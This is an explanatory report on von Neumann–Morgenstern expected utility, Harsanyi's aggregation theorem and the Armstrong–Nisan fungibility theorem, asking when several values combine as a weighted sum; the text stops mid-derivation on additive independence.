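# Combining several values in one von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and the limits of doing so

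## Lotteries, utility functions and the four axioms

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 version starts from four conditions on preferences. An agent that meets them acts as if it assigned a number to each possible outcome and always chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Most people care about several things that conflict. Suppose a parent has one sweet left and two children, Alice and Bob, who both want it. Alice would enjoy it more, but the parent has promised it to Bob. She also wants to be fair to both, and part of her would rather toss a coin than decide. Could a single number for each possible outcome guide her choice?

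### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, in as much detail as the theory in use allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary authors include in the outcome any fact that matters to the person deciding. "Alice gets the sweet" is therefore shorthand for a much longer description that includes Bob's disappointment and the broken promise. It is harder to say whether the description may also include how the parent reached her decision, and much of the later discussion depends on the answer.

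A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. If *A* is the outcome in which Alice gets the sweet and *B* the one in which Bob does, a fair coin toss between them is the lottery 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A sure outcome is a lottery with probability 1 on that outcome. The prizes can themselves be lotteries, in which case the probabilities multiply, so a 60% chance of a 50–50 gamble between *A* and *B* is a 30% chance of each. In this theory, two procedures are the same lottery if they give the same probabilities to the same outcomes.

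Preference is a comparison between two lotteries. *L* ≽ *M* means that the agent finds *L* at least as choiceworthy as *M*. If *L* ≽ *M* but not the reverse, the agent strictly prefers *L*, written *L* ≻ *M*. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written *L* ~ *M*. Some economists equate preference with what an agent chooses, but this report follows most philosophers in treating it as a judgement that explains the choice.

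### The axioms and the theorem

The four VNM axioms hold for all lotteries *L*, *M* and *N*:

- Completeness: *L* ≽ *M* or *M* ≽ *L*. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N*.
- Continuity: if *L* ≽ *M* ≽ *N*, there is a probability *p* at which *M* ~ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N*. Some gamble between the better and the worse lottery exactly matches the one in the middle.
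- Independence: for every *p* above 0 and up to 1, *L* ≽ *M* if and only if *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≽ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*. Mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two lotteries leaves the preference between them unchanged.

None of the four axioms is beyond dispute. Completeness seems a mild requirement until the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares making two more people literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is not obvious that a rational person must have a view on how these compare. Many decision theorists require only that an agent could fill any gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms.

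The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, imagines a child who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. The child should be willing to swap mermaid for astronaut, then astronaut for dinosaur, and then to pay a little to swap dinosaur for mermaid. The child is then back at the start with less money, and the trades can be repeated.

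Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. People will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a very small probability of death, even though they often say they would accept no gamble between dying and winning $10.

The French economist Maurice Allais put forward the most famous counterexample to independence in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. Many people prefer the certain $2,400 in the first choice but the chance of $2,500 in the second. The two choices differ only on 66 of the tickets, where both options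 in a choice pay the same: $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers the $2,400 option in the first choice should therefore prefer it in the second. The people who switch do not feel that they have made a mistake. The prospect of ending with nothing weighs more with them when they could have had $2,400 for certain.

What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, for a finite set of outcomes, is that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* from outcomes to real numbers such that

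*L* ≽ *M* exactly when EU(*L*) ≥ EU(*M*), where EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ).

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the possible outcomes of *L* and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are their probabilities. The function *u* is a VNM utility function, and it is unique up to scale and zero point. Any other function whose expected value ranks lotteries the same way has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive. Similarly, multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the same temperature in Fahrenheit. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem in both directions.

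The theorem does not by itself give anyone a reason to obey the axioms, as Nisan stresses. The circular child illustrates this. A utility function that ranks dinosaur above astronaut above mermaid respects two of the child's three preferences, but following it means choosing dinosaur over mermaid when the child would much rather be a mermaid. Every other ranking also overrides at least one preference. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are known, as they are for a coin. A mountaineer considering a summit attempt has only her own estimate of the weather. For cases like hers, Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences.

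### Building a utility function from one judgement

We can assign utilities to outcomes by asking an agent what risks it would take. Suppose a traveller ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. This ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. Suppose this happens at 3/4. If we set the ends of the scale at *u*(Amsterdam) = 0 and *u*(Cardiff) = 1, the lottery has expected utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Since the traveller finds Bangkok equally good, *u*(Bangkok) = 3/4.

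The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5 instead, Bangkok must be 4, and the new function is 4*u* + 1. Any such change keeps Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and that fraction is the traveller's answer to the question about the lottery.

A companion entry on expected utility, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* series, uses an example to show why the order of outcomes is not enough. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The best outcome is being dry without an umbrella, the next is being dry but encumbered, and the worst is getting wet. If their utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving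 it 4.4, so leaving it is now better. The two sets of utilities describe walkers with different attitudes to risk. The first walker puts being dry but encumbered halfway up the scale, and so would need at least a 50% chance of staying dry to leave the umbrella at home. The second puts it a third of the way up and would need only a one in three chance, which the actual 40% chance exceeds.

### What the numbers record

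VNM utility represents a person's preferences between lotteries. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and the LessWrong essay *VNM expected utility theory* points out that the shared word still causes confusion. A person may give away a fortune, or die to save a child, and have a VNM utility function that scores those outcomes highest. The function doesn't measure moral worth either, since cruel and kind people alike have one if their preferences are consistent. The philosopher John Broome interprets utility as a measure of how good things objectively are, but that interpretation is not part of the mathematics.

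VNM utilities therefore cannot be used to compare one person's gains with another's. Two travellers who both rank the holidays in the order above and are both indifferent at 3/4 have the same utility function, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. So the parent cannot decide whether Alice or Bob should have the sweet by checking whose VNM utility is larger.

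Decision theorists disagree about whether there is anything in an agent's head that utility numbers could measure. Allais thought there was something like strength of desire. Many mid-century theorists, including Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi, treated the function only as a convenient way to represent preferences. The theorem is compatible with both views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several critics' objection that an agent represented by a utility function need not *have* that function in any further sense, because other, less tidy representations fit the same preferences.

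### Why a mixture never beats both its parts

One consequence of the formula matters more than any other for the parent. The expected utility of a mixture of two outcomes is

EU(*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*) = *p* *u*(*A*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*B*).

As *p*, the probability of *A*, rises from 0 to 1, expected utility changes linearly from *u*(*B*) to *u*(*A*), so it never exceeds the higher of the two. A lottery between two outcomes therefore never ranks strictly above both. If the parent is indifferent between Alice's getting the sweet and Bob's getting it, say with a utility of 10 for each, the coin toss also has an expected utility of 10, whatever the coin's bias.

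The independence axiom gives the same result without any numbers. Suppose *A* ~ *B*. By independence, mixing *B* into each with probability 1 − *p* leaves the agent indifferent, so *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* ~ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*B*. The right-hand side is *B*, so the mixture is as good as *B*, and therefore as good as *A*.

Expected utility is linear in probability, but it need not be linear in money or in anything else an outcome contains. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that it could make sense for a rich man, but not for a poor one, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000. If both men's utility is the square root of their wealth, a man with only 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 95 if he keeps them and an expected utility of about 71 if he buys the ticket. A man with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 if he declines and an expected utility of about 1,000.5 if he buys. The poor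 man maximises expected utility by declining and the rich man by buying, so the theory is consistent with caution about money.

Many people in the parent's position would be content for either child to have the sweet but would still strictly prefer to toss a coin for it. This preference makes sense only if the value of having a chance at something is not always proportional to the probability of getting it, as Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*.

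### Several values on one scale

So far *u* has been a single function. Describing the parent's separate concerns requires more terms, most of which come from Nisan's post. A value function scores outcomes by one thing the agent cares about. Nisan's examples include one's own welfare, one's family's welfare, the continued existence of civilisation and the total welfare of all mammals. A weight is the number that multiplies a value function before the agent adds the functions together. A Pareto improvement is a change that is better by at least one of the agent's values and worse by none. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible options (those open to the agent) on which no Pareto improvement is possible.

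Leaving fairness aside for now, we can score each of the parent's options out of ten for the children's happiness and for how well she keeps her promise to Bob. She could also put the sweet away and let Bob have it tomorrow. The last two columns add the scores, with a weight of 1 on happiness and 0.3 or 0.5 on the promise.

| Option | Happiness | Promise | Total, promise weight 0.3 | Total, promise weight 0.5 |
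|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets it now | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Bob gets it now | 6 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Fair coin toss | 8 | 5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Bob gets it tomorrow | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Giving Bob the sweet now is a Pareto improvement on making him wait, since it scores higher on both values. Waiting is therefore off the frontier, and no pair of positive weights would select it. The other three options are all on the frontier, because moving from any one to another gains on one value and loses on the other. The best of these depends on the weights. With a weight of 0.3 on promise-keeping, Alice gets the sweet, and with 0.5, Bob does. At 0.4 the two tie, and the parent would be indifferent to giving up four points of happiness for ten of promise-keeping. The ratio of the two weights is thus the rate at which the parent would trade one value for the other.

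In both totals, the coin toss scores between the two outright gifts, as linearity requires. Adding a column for fairness would not change this. Either way one child ends up with the sweet and the other with none, so the two gifts would presumably get the same fairness score, and the toss, as an average of the two, would get that score too. Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, raised this difficulty in reply to Nisan, suggesting that if an agent values fairness, the function representing fairness may have to take whole lotteries as inputs, whereas a value function takes outcomes.

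That doubt is about whether the parent has a single utility function at all, which depends on whether her preferences obey the axioms. The form of the function, if it exists, is a separate question. The VNM theorem covers only outcomes, not happiness or promises. Adding up the scores in the table was an assumption, and Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions under which they must add up. Even if the function exists and is a weighted sum, it might be one that nobody can write down. Wei Dai made this point too, arguing that people cannot find their own values by introspection in a form they could use for calculation. The parent may be in this position. She could make all the same choices as Nisan's ideal agent and still not know whether her weight on promises was 0.3 or 0.5.

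## Why a coherent agent's values combine as a weighted sum

The parent added two scores to get each total in her table, but she could have multiplied them or used the lower one. Two theorems give reasons for adding. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem shows that if an agent's overall preferences obey the VNM axioms, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its value functions. Stuart Armstrong's theorem, which Nisan restated in *A fungibility theorem*, applies even to an agent that has no utility function. It shows that unless the agent's policy maximises some weighted sum of its value functions, another policy would give it more of something it values and no less of the others.

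### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi wrote about a society, in which an observer has to turn the preferences of many people into one ranking. Nothing in the mathematics requires them to be people, so each can stand instead for one value within a single agent. The theorem then has three premises:

- Taken alone, each value ranks lotteries in a way that obeys the VNM axioms. It therefore has a VNM utility function *v*ᵢ, which serves as its value function.
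- The agent's overall preferences also obey the axioms, and so have a VNM utility function *U*.
- If two lotteries are equally good by every one of the values, the agent is indifferent between them. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

It follows that there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and a constant *c* such that

*U* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ + *c*.

The constant does not affect any choice. Pareto indifference amounts to assuming that the list of values is complete. If the parent also cared about a quiet house, she might prefer one of two lotteries that matched on happiness and promise-keeping, so quiet would have to be added to the list.

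The proof has two steps. The first shows that a lottery's expected utility depends only on its list of expected scores, one for each value. For the parent's coin toss, the list is (8, 5), with happiness first. Any other lottery with the same list is equally good by every value, so by Pareto indifference the agent must give it the same expected utility. We can therefore write expected utility as *F*(list).

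The second step uses mixtures. Suppose one lottery has the list *x* and another has the list *y*. A mixture with probability *p* of the first has the list *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, because expected scores are averages. The mixture's expected utility is an average in the same proportions, so

*F*(*px* + (1 − *p*)*y*) = *pF*(*x*) + (1 − *p*)*F*(*y*).

So *F* changes at a constant rate along the straight line between any two lists. The only functions that do this are weighted sums of the entries plus a constant.

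Multiplying the scores would violate Pareto indifference. If the parent multiplied her two scores, Alice's getting the sweet would have a utility of 10 × 0 = 0 and Bob's getting it 6 × 10 = 60, so the coin toss would have an expected utility of 30. A sure outcome with scores of 8 and 5 would have a utility of 40. But the toss also has expected scores of 8 and 5, so the two options are equally good by each value, and Pareto indifference requires them to have the same utility.

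Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version of the proof that brings out what the premises commit an agent to. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one prospect it is 50–50 whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, exactly one of them gets the fruit they like, and it is 50–50 which. Ann has the same half chance of an apple either way, and Bob the same half chance of a strawberry. The two prospects are therefore equally good for each of them, and so equally good overall. If a coconut for both has a utility of 0, then

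½*U*(apple, strawberry) = ½*U*(apple, coconut) + ½*U*(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the utility of satisfying both people is the sum of the utilities of satisfying each alone. There can be no bonus when both do well and no penalty when only one does. Anyone who thinks such patterns matter in themselves has to reject a premise. Some philosophers, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, apply the Pareto condition only to final results, not to prospects, while others give up independence.

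### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. An agent that wanted its family to suffer as much as possible would satisfy this condition, since it would be indifferent between any two lotteries that were equally good for the family. Pivato gives stronger conditions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever the first is at least as good by every value, the weights can all be nonnegative. If the agent also strictly prefers a lottery that is better by some value and worse by none, the weights can all be positive.

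The weights are unique, apart from a common multiple, if for each value there are two lotteries that differ in that value and in no other. Total welfare and average welfare, both of which are on Nisan's list of things a person might care about, don't meet this condition when the population size is constant, because each is then a multiple of the other. An agent could shift weight between them without changing any of its choices. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give a similar case in which *v*₃ = 2*v*₁ + 2*v*₂. The utility function 2*v*₁ + 2*v*₂ is then the same as −*v*₁ − *v*₂ + 1.5*v*₃, so the negative weights don't mean that the agent dislikes *v*₁ or *v*₂.

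AlexMennen, a contributor to LessWrong, replaces Pareto indifference with premises that may be easier to accept. The post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, is about building an AI that acts for a whole population. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for what such an AI should want.) For a single agent, the axioms become:

1. The agent and each of its values obey the VNM axioms.
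2. If *A* is better than *B* by every value, the agent prefers *A* to *B*.
3. There is at least one pair of options of which one is better by every value.

These imply Pareto indifference. Let *A* and *B* be equally good by every value, and let *C* be better than *D* by every value, as the third axiom allows. Then *A* mixed with a small chance of *C* is better by every value than *B* mixed with the same chance of *D*, so the agent prefers it. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the agent cannot strictly prefer *B* to *A*. Swapping *C* and *D* shows that it cannot strictly prefer *A* to *B* either, so it is indifferent.

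AlexMennen accepts that an agent does no harm by having a preference of its own if that preference only breaks exact ties between its values. But a preference with any strength in the utility function would outweigh a sufficiently small improvement on every value at once, so the agent would sometimes choose an option that was worse by every one of its values. The new axioms still allow zero weights, since an agent that attended to only one of its values would satisfy them.

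### What inconsistent trade-offs cost

Harsanyi's theorem applies only to people whose preferences obey the VNM axioms, and few people's preferences always do. Nisan wanted a theorem that would give everyone else a reason to adopt a utility function, even one that overrode some of their preferences.

Suppose an agent cares about its own welfare and its family's, and let (3, 0) mean three units of its own welfare and none of its family's. In one choice it takes (0, 1) over (3, 0), and in another it takes (1, 0) over (0, 2). Together these choices give it (1, 1), but the opposite choices would have given it (3, 2), which is more for itself and more for its family. Neither choice looks like a mistake on its own, because each refused option was better by one value and worse by the other, and a person may well sacrifice a lot for their family one day and look after themselves the next.

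The two choices require incompatible rates of exchange between the agent's own welfare and its family's. Giving up three units of its own welfare for one of its family's makes sense only if the agent values a unit of its family's welfare at least three times as much as a unit of its own. Giving up two units of its family's welfare for one of its own makes sense only if it values a unit of its family's welfare at most half as much as a unit of its own. The table shows the four possible combinations of choices, with the weights on family welfare that would lead an agent to each.

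| First choice | Second choice | Total | Weight on family welfare, if own welfare has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | below ½ |
| (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | between ½ and 3 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | above 3 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | none |

Switching to a fixed weight is an improvement by both values only if the weight is between ½ and 3. With a weight of ¼, for example, the agent would get (4, 0), which is worse for its family than the (1, 1) it had before. The agent therefore has a reason to adopt a weighted sum with a weight in that range.

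Armstrong reached the same idea through bargaining, in *If you don't know the name of the game*. Two players can divide a few euros, or one particular player can have an aircraft carrier and the other nothing. A standard rule for fair bargains, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives that player half a chance of the carrier and the other half a chance of €3. If the players must agree on a rule before they know which of them will have the carrier option, Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each a quarter chance of the carrier and a quarter chance of €3. If they agree that whoever has the option takes it, each has half a chance of the carrier. Both players are therefore worse off applying the fair rule within each game than trading one player's utility against the other's at a constant rate across all games.

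Armstrong proved that this holds generally for two players. Suppose the players fix a number μ and, in every game, choose the result that maximises *U*₁ + μ*U*₂, where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their utilities. No other way of playing can then be better for both, because it would have to reach a higher value of *U*₁ + μ*U*₂ in at least one game. In the discussion that followed, Armstrong wrote that each change in μ decreases utility. The converse is harder to prove, and Nisan applied it to a single agent with many values.

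### The Armstrong–Nisan theorem

A policy is a plan that says what to do after every possible sequence of observations. Choosing a policy means making all of one's future decisions at once, so the two choices above become a single choice among four policies. Let *v*ᵢ(π) be the expected score on value *i* if the agent follows policy π. Suppose that for any two policies and any probability *p*, there is a third policy whose expected score on every value is the average of theirs, in the proportions *p* and 1 − *p*. An agent with a suitably biased coin has such a policy: toss the coin today and follow whichever policy it selects. The theorem is that if π is Pareto-optimal, which means that it lies on the Pareto frontier, then π maximises

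*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

for some nonnegative weights that are not all zero. Without the last proviso the theorem would be trivial, since every policy maximises a sum in which all the weights are zero.

The proof is easiest to picture with two values. Each policy is a point on a graph, with the agent's own expected welfare on the horizontal axis and its family's on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies can give any point on the straight line between them, so the achievable points form a convex region, meaning one with no dents or holes. In the example, the region is a parallelogram with corners at (1, 1), (4, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 3).

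Every improvement on a Pareto-optimal point, such as (3, 2), lies in the quarter of the graph above it and to its right. That quarter is also convex, and it contains no achievable point except (3, 2) itself. A straight line can separate any two convex regions that share at most their edges. Here the line runs through (3, 2), with the parallelogram on one side and the improvements on the other. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the improvements.

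Points with the same weighted sum lie on a downward-sloping line. When both weights are 1, the line through (3, 2) contains the points whose two scores add up to 5. The other corners of the parallelogram have totals of 4, 3 and 2, so (3, 2) is the best achievable point for those weights. Because (3, 2) is a corner, the line can tilt a little and still touch the parallelogram only there, so a range of weights selects this policy. For a point partway along an edge, the line must run along the edge, so only one ratio of weights works. With three values the line becomes a plane, and with more than three it becomes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. *Proof of fungibility theorem*, Nisan's appendix to the original post, gives the argument for any finite number of values.

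The theorem would be false without mixing. Suppose the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None improves on another, so all three are Pareto-optimal, but (4, 4) does not maximize any weighted sum. With equal weights of 1, it scores 8 and the others score 10. With unequal weights that also add up to 2, it still scores 8 and one of the others scores more than 10. If the agent can toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), it can have an expected (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) by both values, so (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

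A policy can be Pareto-optimal and still require a weight of zero. Suppose the frontier is a quarter-circle running from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but if the second value has any positive weight, a point slightly further up the curve has a higher total. If zero weights are allowed, though, a policy may maximise the sum even when another policy does better on the value with no weight and equally well on the rest. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) found an exact condition in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it survives some sequence of rounds, with no more rounds than there are values. Each round has its own weights and keeps only the remaining policies that maximise the weighted sum, and the weights in the last round are all positive. One round with positive weights is enough when, as in the parallelogram, the agent has finitely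 many basic policies and mixes between them at random.

### What the theorem assumes

The Armstrong–Nisan theorem does not require the agent's overall preferences to obey any of the VNM axioms. To conclude from it that a real agent ought to maximise a weighted sum, one has to assume a good deal else:

- The agent has a finite list of values, and each is a function from outcomes to real numbers.
- When a choice affects the expected score on only one value, the agent wants that expected score to be as high as possible.
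- The expected scores are finite, and the agent works them all out from the same probabilities.
- The agent can commit itself now to a policy for the whole of its future, and computing the best one is no obstacle.
- It can choose between policies at random, and none of its values depends on whether it does so.
- A Pareto-optimal policy exists. One does if the region of achievable points is bounded and includes its own edges, but not if every policy has another slightly better one.

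The assumption about expected scores on a single value is stronger than it looks. Many people who care about money would turn down a fair bet for a large part of their savings, so even with everything else held constant, they don't want the highest expected amount of money. Bernoulli's poor man, whose utility is the square root of his wealth, is one of them, though he can still satisfy the assumption if the value function on his list is the square root of wealth. AlexMennen gave the general condition in a comment on Nisan's post. When the expected scores on the other values are held constant, the agent's utility must rise linearly with the expected score on this one, and it must not depend on how widely the other scores vary around their averages. Values that complement each other, as food and water do for someone trying to survive, can break this condition.

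Another commenter objected that the theorem just restates Harsanyi's, since each value has to be VNM-rational on its own. Nisan replied that Harsanyi also assumes a rational overall preference, whereas here the overall utility function is part of the conclusion. So someone torn between several aims, each consistent on its own, can deny having an overall utility function, and the theorem still gives them a reason to adopt one.

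Harsanyi's weights are part of the agent's utility function and stay the same whatever options are available, whereas the Armstrong–Nisan theorem gives weights for one policy in one feasible set. Wei Dai pointed out that an agent that picked a Pareto-optimal option in every situation might need different weights each time. Nisan replied that an agent that assigns probabilities to the situations it may meet makes a single choice, which policy to follow, and that a Pareto-optimal policy has the same weights in every situation. Those weights then depend partly on the agent's beliefs.

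Requiring a single set of beliefs is reasonable for one agent, but it is a serious restriction when the values belong to different people. Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that Harsanyi's result does not hold for two people who differ in both their utilities and their probabilities. According to *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), a machine acting for two such people has to shift weight over time towards the person whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

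To make the assumption about randomising hold, Nisan treated the agent and its coin as if they were outside the world, so that no value function could depend on how the agent decided. The theorem therefore does not cover a parent who values tossing a coin for its own sake.

### Whether the numbers measure goodness

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare. The utilities it adds up are VNM utilities, which come from choices between lotteries.

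An example from Mongin and Pivato shows that differences in VNM utility need not match differences in satisfaction. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to $500 for certain. That person's VNM utility must rise more from $500 to $1,000 than from nothing to $500. This inequality only restates the choice about risk. It doesn't show that the second $500 would bring more satisfaction than the first, because the person may simply enjoy gambling.

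John Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), added that even the plus signs are a matter of convention. Suppose we replace each value's expected score by the number *e* raised to that power. The new scores rank lotteries exactly as the old ones did, but the agent now maximises a product:

(e^E*v*₁)^*w*₁ × (e^E*v*₂)^*w*₂.

This doesn't conflict with the failure of multiplication in the parent's case, because the new scores aren't VNM utilities, since a lottery's score is no longer the average of its outcomes' scores. Weymark argues that the axioms concern only the ranking, and the ranking gives no reason to use one kind of score over the other.

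Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by supplying the independent concept of welfare. Their classical utilitarian ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, measured without reference to lotteries. Each person's welfare numbers rank these outcomes as that person does, but are not assumed to match the person's VNM utilities. If the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while obeying the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference, then by Harsanyi's theorem the extended ranking maximises a weighted sum of VNM utilities. So if one sure outcome has more total welfare than another, it also has a higher weighted sum of VNM utilities.

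This is possible only if the two measures are essentially the same. If one unit of welfare moves from Ann to Bob, total welfare is unchanged, so the weighted total of VNM utility must be unchanged too, and Bob's weighted gain must equal Ann's weighted loss. Since this holds whatever levels the two start from, each person's VNM utility must rise at a constant rate with their welfare. (The full proof also requires that outcomes vary continuously and that people's welfare levels can vary independently.) VNM utility is then welfare on a different scale, and any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions maximises a weighted sum of welfare. The weights may still be unequal, so this does not establish Bentham's doctrine, which counts everyone's welfare equally.

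The argument works only if the utilitarian can extend the ranking in this way. Suppose people are cautious about welfare itself, so that their VNM utility is the square root of their welfare. Nine units for Ann and none for Bob gives more total welfare than four units each, 9 against 8, but less total VNM utility, 3 against 4. No weights on the two VNM utilities can make their sum agree with total welfare both in this case and in the one where Ann and Bob swap places, so the extension doesn't exist and the argument doesn't apply. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi could not consistently reject the assumption and that they know of no utilitarian who would. Their result is therefore a good answer on behalf of utilitarians who already accept expected utility and the Pareto condition, but someone who thinks caution about welfare is reasonable need not accept it.

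The critics also sometimes claim too much. Mongin and Pivato observe that the most vehement critics start from the fact that VNM utility might not measure strength of preference and conclude that it does not. Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, questions whether "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own that VNM utility could match or fail to match.

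The dispute matters less for one agent deciding what to do. The parent needs numbers that rank her options, and VNM utilities do that whatever else they measure. She would go wrong only if she read more into them, for instance by taking a weight of 0.3 on promises as proof that promises matter less than happiness. The weight would be 3 if she scored promises out of one instead of ten. The Armstrong–Nisan theorem assumes the link that Sen found missing. It takes as given that the value functions measure things such as the welfare of all mammals, and that the agent cares about the expected amount of each.

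## Values that interact: when a weighted sum is the wrong form

An agent can obey all four VNM axioms and still not add up the things it would list as its values. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* gave an example. An agent needs food and water, and *f* units of food with *w* units of water (up to 1,000 of each) keep it alive for

0.001*f* + 0.001*w* + min(*f*, *w*) days,

where min(*f*, *w*) is the smaller of the two amounts. The two small terms mean that more of either is always slightly better. The agent wants to maximise the expected number of days.

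| Option | Expected food | Expected water | Expected days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 100 | 100 | 100.2 |
| 1,000 of food, no water | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 of water, no food | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Coin toss between the last two | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| 500 of each | 500 | 500 | 501 |

If the first four options are available, the agent should take 100 of each. The coin toss has five times as much expected food and water, but the agent would be dead after a day. Maximising a weighted sum of food and water would also kill the agent. If the two weights add up to 2, 100 of each scores 200, while 1,000 of the resource with the larger weight scores at least 1,000.

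The agent's preferences obey the VNM axioms because it ranks options by expected days, which is an expected utility. But they violate Pareto indifference, a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. The last two options in the table have the same expected food and the same expected water, yet one is 500 days better. The preferences also violate the Armstrong–Nisan theorem's assumption that when options differ in only one expected score, the agent prefers the option where that score is higher. With 3 units of water and no food, the agent would rather have 3 units of food for certain than a 50% chance of 7 units, even though the gamble offers more expected food. It would live for three days with the certain food, but only a day and a half on average with the gamble.

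Replacing the amount with a curved function of it, such as its logarithm, doesn't work here, though another commenter suggested it. It is the usual remedy for caution, which that last choice resembles, and it worked for Bernoulli's poor man. To see why it fails here, suppose instead that the agent survives for *f* × *w* days. With 3 units of water it now prefers the 50% chance of 7 units of food, which gives 10.5 days on average against 9, so it isn't cautious about food. But it would still rather have 1 unit of food and 2 of water, and live for two days, than toss a coin between 4 units of food alone and 4 of water alone, because it would die at once either way. The toss has more expected food and the same expected water, but no chance of getting both together.

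### Additive independence and utility independence

Decision analysts, who advise people on choices with conflicting objectives, have studied interactions like this since the 1960s. Their subject is called multi-attribute utility theory, and its classic text is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. An attribute is a scale, such as the number of days survived, that measures how far an outcome achieves one objective.

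The VNM theorem gives every combination of attributes a utility, but as Abbas points out in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (2010), it puts no major restriction on the form of the function. We could in principle ask the agent to judge each combination separately, but even ten yes-or-no concerns have 1,024 combinations, whereas an additive function needs only ten numbers, one for each concern. Decision theorists therefore look for conditions on preferences that allow a simpler form.

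The condition for adding is additive independence. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions*, defined it for two attributes through 50–50 gambles. Take any two levels of the first attribute, *x* and *x*′, and any two of the second, *y* and *y*′. The agent must be indifferent between

- a coin toss between (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′), and
- a coin toss between (*x*, *y*′) and (*x*′, *y*).

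Both tosses give the same chance of each level of each attribute, and differ only in which levels come together. (The apples and strawberries in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof had this pattern.) For a VNM agent, indifference means that *u*(*x*, *y*) + *u*(*x*′, *y*′) = *u*(*x*, *y*′) + *u*(*x*′, *y*), and so

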